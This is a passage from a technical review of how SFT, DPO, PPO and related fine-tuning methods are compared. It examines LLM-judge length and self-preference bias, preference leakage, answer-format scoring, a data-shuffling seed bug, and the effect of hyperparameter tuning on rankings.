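The objection is a good reason to report both win rates, but not to rely on the plain one. GPT-4 Turbo gained 14 points on AlpacaEval when one sentence in the prompt asked for more detail. If DPO or PPO does no more than that, a developer could get the same benefit by changing the prompt. Researchers could test this by telling the SFT model to write in more detail, then comparing it with the preference-trained model at similar lengths.

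Recent results disagree on how serious the problem still is. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (at most about 0.01). However, they used a single set of judging instructions and warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere. They also measured the correlation on ordinary pairs of answers, where differences in quality can hide an effect of length.

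In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test, in which a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. Taken together, reward models and judge models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Length was also one of the features on which judge models disagreed most with people. The models tested were somewhat older, so newer judges may do better.

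### When the judge also helped with the training

Suppose GPT-4 slightly prefers answers with bullet points. If it labels the preference pairs, the chosen answers will contain more bullet points than the rejected ones, and DPO or PPO can learn to add them. If GPT-4 also judges the test, it will score answers higher for those bullet points. SFT on the chosen answers also picks up some of this style, but its training objective doesn't reward exaggerating it, whereas DPO's does, as Geng and colleagues showed in their experiment with section headings.

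Many studies train on UltraFeedback and evaluate with AlpacaEval, which both rely on GPT-4's preferences. Such a shared source can be misleading. In AlpacaFarm, PPO's gain from the noisy simulated labels disappeared when people judged the answers.

A judge can favour SFT even more when its own model family wrote the demonstrations. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral 7B on answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the copies. Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours the model trained on its own answers. If two evenly matched models each win 61.8% of comparisons under the related judge and 38.2% under the other, the score is 23.6%.

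| Use of the judge's data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers the judge wrote | 23.6 |
| DPO on pairs the judge labelled | 5.2 |
| A few of the judge's answers in the prompt, no training | −2.7 |

In this experiment, training on the judge's answers distorted the result much more than training on its labels, probably because answers pass on more of the judge's style. This suggests that the GPT-4 judge in the study by Sharma and colleagues helped the winning SFT recipe more than it helped DPO.

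The leakage score for DPO is small, but evenly matched models would still differ by about 5 points between the two judges. Well-run DPO and PPO often differ by less than that. The comparison of training methods used only one pair of judges, and the effect varied a lot in the wider experiment. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, SFT produced almost no leakage.

Judges could not reliably recognise answers from their own students, but a small classifier identified which student wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. In another test, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and other questions with definite answers.

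Judging with a different model from the data generator's family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The leakage score was 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the data generator and 2.8% when it came from an older series. Awuni and colleagues found a related effect even in models that had not been deliberately trained on a judge's data. They compared how the same family's answers fared with different judges, to avoid mistaking good answers for favouritism. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family. The median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points. The scales differ, but the comparison shows that a change of judge could easily reorder closely matched models.

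Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own model family rather than another. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, but that does not prove familiarity caused the effect.

Other studies differ on which judges have the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges after controlling for quality, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, seven of eight judges favoured their own answers even when they were asked only to rank answers by overall quality.

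Researchers increasingly use one judge for training and another for testing, but the two are not always independent. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B to train some of its models and the larger GPT-OSS-120B to test all of them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained its judges on labels from GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the standard for evaluation. The second paper's approach is a sensible way to study how well a judge can stand in for a known standard, but it can't show whether people would prefer the final models.

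### Style, correctness and human taste

Some studies replace the judge with a reward model that scores each answer. If PPO trained against that same reward model, its score mostly measures how well the optimisation worked, rather than the quality of the answers. A separate reward model is better, but it may have learned similar mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same preference collection. On vague answers and on answers full of jargon, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority more than half the time. Automatic truthfulness scores can mislead similarly, as they did for InstructGPT on TruthfulQA.

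Judge models can also reward style more than correctness. Feuer and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, using ArenaHard and a large set of tests with known answers. The table gives the change in points after DPO.

| SFT data | ArenaHard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
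| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's scores rose with all three SFT datasets, while world knowledge scores fell each time. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. The ArenaHard gains may still be partly real, because the other tests don't measure whether an answer is clear or well organised, but the gains are not evidence that the model has become more accurate.

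The same team then altered the answers of the DPO-trained Magpie model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A penalty for heavy shortening is reasonable, since it can remove helpful explanation even when the facts remain, but it is harder to defend penalizing a false statement only about a fifth as much.

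*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, which contains pairs of answers where the worse one looks better. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On easier pairs, their median agreement was 89%. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations apparently contained some of the information needed to pick the better answer, but the verdicts did not reflect it. The LLMBar pairs are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate on ordinary answers should be lower, but they resemble the answers of a model that has learned to look good to its judge.

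Human raters have biases too. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers tended to choose longer answers. In a sample of the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, an answer with lists was preferred to one without them in 65.5% of cases. In the controlled pairs, reward models' choices about lists conflicted with the human majority only about 15% of the time. Judge models chose the flattering answer 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

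Chatbot Arena's voters may also reward a confident style when they can't easily check the facts. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena therefore shows that it predicts these voters' preferences well, but not that either ranking puts the most accurate models first.

### Checking a reported gain

When a study reports that DPO or PPO beats SFT on open-ended tasks, readers can make four checks:

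1. **Length.** Look for the length-corrected win rate and the average length of each model's answers. If the lead mostly disappears after correction, the SFT model might do as well with an instruction to give more detail.
2. **A second judge.** The new judge should come from a family that supplied neither the demonstrations nor the preference labels, and it should see each pair in both orders. High agreement with people is not enough to recommend a judge. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
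3. **Human ratings.** Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should have time to check its claims. The number of comparisons matters too. With 400 comparisons and no ties, a 55% win rate is only two standard errors above an even score.
4. **Tasks with known answers.** Mathematics, factual questions and programs that check explicit instructions can reveal losses that a judge misses, as they did in the long PPO run on Tülu 2.

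## How tuning, random seeds and model size change the ranking

Even when a program checks the answers, which removes the influence of a judge's preferences, the ranking of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning can change. In Li's experiments on school mathematics, SFT beat DPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it with one of 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but answer format explains part of it, and every method used the same learning rate at every size. Other experiments have found that a poor choice of settings can lower performance by more than DPO improves it over SFT.

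### The same methods at four sizes

Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes in about 240 runs and tested them mainly on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The core comparison covers eight methods. SFT trained the models to imitate the reference solutions, while DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO used answers the model had generated. KTO can work without pairs of answers because it needs only a good or bad label for each one. The other three methods are versions of GRPO. The table shows the share of problems solved and includes only the best GRPO version, SGRPO.

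| Method | 0.5 billion (%) | 1.5 billion (%) | 3 billion (%) | 7 billion, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not tested | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not tested | not tested |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO led SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. At 7 billion, SimPO rose from last place to first, and SFT fell to last, scoring barely above the model it started from. SGRPO needed two GPUs per run, so Li left it out at the two larger sizes. The study therefore can't show whether SGRPO would have kept its lead.

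The differences at 1.5 billion parameters almost disappeared on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Five methods that spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K spanned only 0.54 points on MATH, from 26.5% (DPO) to 27.0% (SFT). With 5,000 problems, the standard error of a single score is about 0.63 points, so the order on MATH means very little. The models' average scores on three tests of general reasoning were also within half a point of each other. All the training problems came from GSM8K, so the large gaps there evidently reflect how well each method learned that task rather than a general improvement in mathematics.

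### How much of the reversal is answer format

The scores in the table count a final answer only if it is in a set format. Li also scored the answers with a more lenient rule, which allows the number to appear anywhere in the text. The choice of rule changes the ranking at 7 billion parameters.

| Method, 7 billion parameters | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
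| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, and DPO moves into first place. The study's most striking reversal therefore depends mostly on how the program reads the answers. Li also names answer format as a cause, but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

The lenient rule can also mark correct answers wrong. Rules of this kind often take the last number in the text, so a model that keeps writing after a correct answer can lose the point. SimPO scored almost 5 points lower under the lenient rule, even though that rule should accept more answers. If we give each model the better of its two scores, SimPO leads SFT by 5.5 points. DPO's lead over SFT is more robust, at 7.4 points with the strict rule and 4.7 with the lenient one. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT led DPO under both rules,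 so answer format alone does not explain why the order of these two methods reverses with model size.

Format matters far more at 3 billion parameters. The starting model scored 10.7% with the strict rule and 62.9% with the lenient one. In Li's original runs, SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the lenient score by 19, to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the lenient score slightly further. SFT's apparent improvement may therefore be somewhat better formatting combined with a large loss of mathematical ability.

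This also weakens Li's estimate that model size accounts for about 50 points, far more than any choice of method. For DPO, moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 67 points under the strict rule but 42 under the lenient one. The models' strict scores fell when size increased from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the results are hard to read as a simple effect of size.

### What else changed with size

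All the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, while the main runs on smaller models updated every parameter. To test whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full updates, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li infers that model size, not LoRA, caused the reversal.

That inference is weak, because the strict scores at 3 billion parameters mostly measure format. Full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters also exceeded the hardware's capacity, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA affects the methods differently at that size. The SimPO scores with and without LoRA match to two decimals, and so do the SFT scores from the LoRA run and the original full run. These matches should be checked, because they are surprising for two different ways of training.

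Every run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so SFT may have gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters partly because the model had hardly trained. DPO gained 8 points at the same rate, so the rate was not too low for DPO.

The best learning rate can also change with model size. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ at every size. On chat benchmarks, the two smallest models had similar rankings of the nine settings, as did the three largest, but settings that ranked high for the small models tended to rank low for the large ones. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

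Those results come from a different Qwen generation and from full chat training rather than mathematics, so they don't show which learning rate Li should have used. But they show that a fixed setting can favour DPO at one model size and hurt it at another. A ranking that reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters at one learning rate may therefore change after tuning at each size.

SFT and DPO also learned from different answers, which may matter more as the model improves. The smallest starting model solved a fifth of the problems, so it had a lot to learn from the reference solutions. The largest already solved three quarters, and its own worked answers may have been better examples than the reference solutions. An SFT run on the chosen answers from the preference pairs would have tested this explanation.

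Li started with models that had already gone through instruction training because most developers start from such models. SFT in this study is therefore an additional round, so its weak result at 7 billion parameters doesn't apply to the first supervised stage after pretraining. The GSM8K score measures correctness, so the ranking may not hold for answers that people judge.

### Three seeds, one run

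A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In fine-tuning, it usually determines the order of the training examples, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the result depends on chance. Li ran DPO at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds, but the three runs were copies of each other, so their identical scores of 51.18% don't show that the result is stable.

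The cause was a bug in how Li's code shuffled the data. The code used DistributedSampler, a PyTorch component that shuffles the examples and divides them among GPUs. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code did not pass it the training seed. Since fine-tuning also started from the same weights each time, every offline run made the same updates in the same order.

Li noticed the problem afterwards, fixed it and retrained the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters. These are the strict GSM8K scores:

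| Method | Score with the bug (%) | Three new runs (%) | New average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 |

The order of the methods stayed the same, and SFT's lead over DPO was much larger than the variation between runs. But DPO and SimPO originally scored higher than in any of their new runs. KTO's best run beat all three IPO runs, and its worst lost to two of the DPO runs, so with a single run of each method, chance could have put KTO ahead of IPO or behind DPO.

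Li repeated some runs at 3 billion parameters too, where two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did no corrected runs at 7 billion. The reported standard deviations of zero at that size come from the bug, so each method's score there is effectively the result of a single run.

### What an error bar leaves out

The error bar on a benchmark score usually comes from the number of test questions. If a model solves a share $p$ of $N$ problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or about 1.4 points for a score of 55% on GSM8K. This estimates how much one trained model's score would change with a different set of similar questions, but not how much the score would change if researchers retrained the model.

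*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variation between training runs by repeating one recipe with new seeds, keeping the data, number of training steps and test the same. This variation was roughly twice as large as the usual error from test questions. If the two are independent, the total error is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.2$ times the usual figure.

With lenient scoring, DPO leads SFT by 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters, about three times the standard error from the test questions. If scores at that size also varied by 2 points from run to run, the lead would be only about 1.5 times the combined error, and the reversal would be plausible but far from certain.

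Researchers can estimate how many runs they need with a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, works through a case with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 100. Using the variation between test prompts as $\sigma$ would give a meaningless answer.

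Li's runs varied less than that. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting the gap of about 2 points between KTO and DPO would take roughly 15 runs per method, five times as many as Li had. Detecting the larger gap between SFT and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters would take far fewer.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, the original and 19 variants, with five seeds each at 1.5 billion parameters. If every variant performed no differently from the original and the tests were independent, at least one comparison would still pass the 5% significance threshold 62% of the time. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0026.

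No variant beat the original by this standard. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it scored 11.5 points lower than the original.

This is good evidence against trusting small advantages that papers claim for new DPO variants, but it doesn't show that the variants are equally good. The original DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in this experiment. By the formula above, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points, and the Bonferroni correction raises the detectable difference to more than 5. Li states that the design could detect differences of 1 point, which is inconsistent with such a large spread.

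The spread is also hard to interpret. Twelve of the 20 versions finished with identical training losses for all five seeds, apparently because of the same data-shuffling bug, yet their test scores differ. The p-values may therefore not measure the variation between independent training runs.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Besides the shared learning rate, Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for all the preference methods in the core comparison. Using the same settings doesn't give each method an equal chance to do well. Equal tuning means putting the same effort into finding good settings for each method, even if the resulting values differ.

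SimPO shows how much one shared number can change its meaning. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\Big] - \gamma\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin, which Li set to 0.5. SimPO, unlike DPO, averages over tokens, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the two averages must differ by 5 before the model reaches the target. A typical token in the chosen answer would then have to be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. Real pairs will rarely get there, so SimPO keeps pushing hard on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

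SimPO's poor results with small models may therefore come from these settings rather than from the method. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method on Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on ArenaHard. Li's GRPO results are open to a similar doubt. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version called CISPO solved only 5.2% of the problems, far fewer than the untrained model, while SGRPO solved 58.0%.

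*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that an apparent difference between several LoRA variants disappeared when they were tuned equally. It tested them on commonsense questions with Gemma 3 1B, averaging three runs at each learning rate. All the variants reached about 37% at their best rates. One needed a rate more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA, so a test at a single shared rate could have made either method look much worse.

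Bad settings can make a DPO model worse than the SFT model. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues' best DPO model scored 176 Elo points above the SFT model, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. Their worst DPO model scored 295 points below the best, or 119 points below SFT. They ran each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large between the best and worst.

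Settings borrowed from a published recipe can work badly on new data. Mahadik and colleagues chose the best of nine settings on the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data, then trained the same models on UltraFeedback. For the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the chosen setting was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Choosing settings by their loss on held-out preference pairs was also unreliable, and at 0.6 billion parameters it led to the worst setting for chat.

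### Seventeen algorithms with the same budget

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to tune each method equally. They did more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, testing 17 algorithms on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues. Each algorithm had three settings to tune, with three values each, for 27 combinations. The table gives selected win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model.

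| Method | Reddit summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO with fresh pairs | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm without PPO's limit on the size of each update, matched DPO and beat PPO on both tasks. This study used DPO with new preferences collected during training, so the result doesn't show how well DPO works with stored pairs. IPO was among the best methods for summaries but barely beat SFT in dialogue, although the paper lists it among the consistently strong algorithms.

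Giving each method the same number of trials didn't tune them all equally well. For PPO, the search covered the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature. It left out batch size and advantage normalisation, two of the changes that had made PPO work well on programming problems in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Most of the best runs also used the lowest learning rate in the search, so many of the algorithms might have improved at an even lower one. The result is evidence that PPO is hard to tune on a small budget, but not that it is worse than DPO when both are well tuned.

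The evaluation adds more uncertainty. With 200 test prompts, the 11-point gap between DPO and PPO on summaries is about 2.3 standard errors, not counting variation between seeds. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a measured win rate of 69% would imply a true rate of 98%, which is hard to believe. The judge probably shared some preferences with the reward model used in training, which would favour the methods that best exploited them.

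### How large a search is enough?

A larger search raises a method's reported score even if the method is no better. Suppose two methods are identical, and the scores from different settings follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of six runs will be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 will be about 2 above. Some of length-normalised DPO's lead in the Tülu 3 comparison may have come from its larger search.

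The best evidence on how many hyperparameter settings to try comes from robot control and video games, not language models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning from stored data. They trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually with about 200 trials for each algorithm on each dataset. In the continuous control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle. A team could therefore find good settings for every method and still misjudge which is best.

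With careful tuning, simple imitation reached the middle of the ranking in continuous control, although it often comes near the bottom in published comparisons. On Atari games, a version that imitates only the better examples came first. SFT is the equivalent method for language models, so a weak SFT baseline may be poorly tuned, just as a weak PPO baseline may be, although the size of the effect may differ.

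Omi and colleagues also found that, across the whole search, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running extra seeds on an untuned method therefore gives a precise estimate of a score that tuning would probably change. Extra seeds become useful once a search has found good settings.

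A search over settings need not train every run to the end. In Mahadik and colleagues' main experiment, the ranking of settings after 30% of a DPO run correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at 30% also finished best. A team could stop the weaker runs early and use the saved computation to repeat each method's best setting with new seeds.
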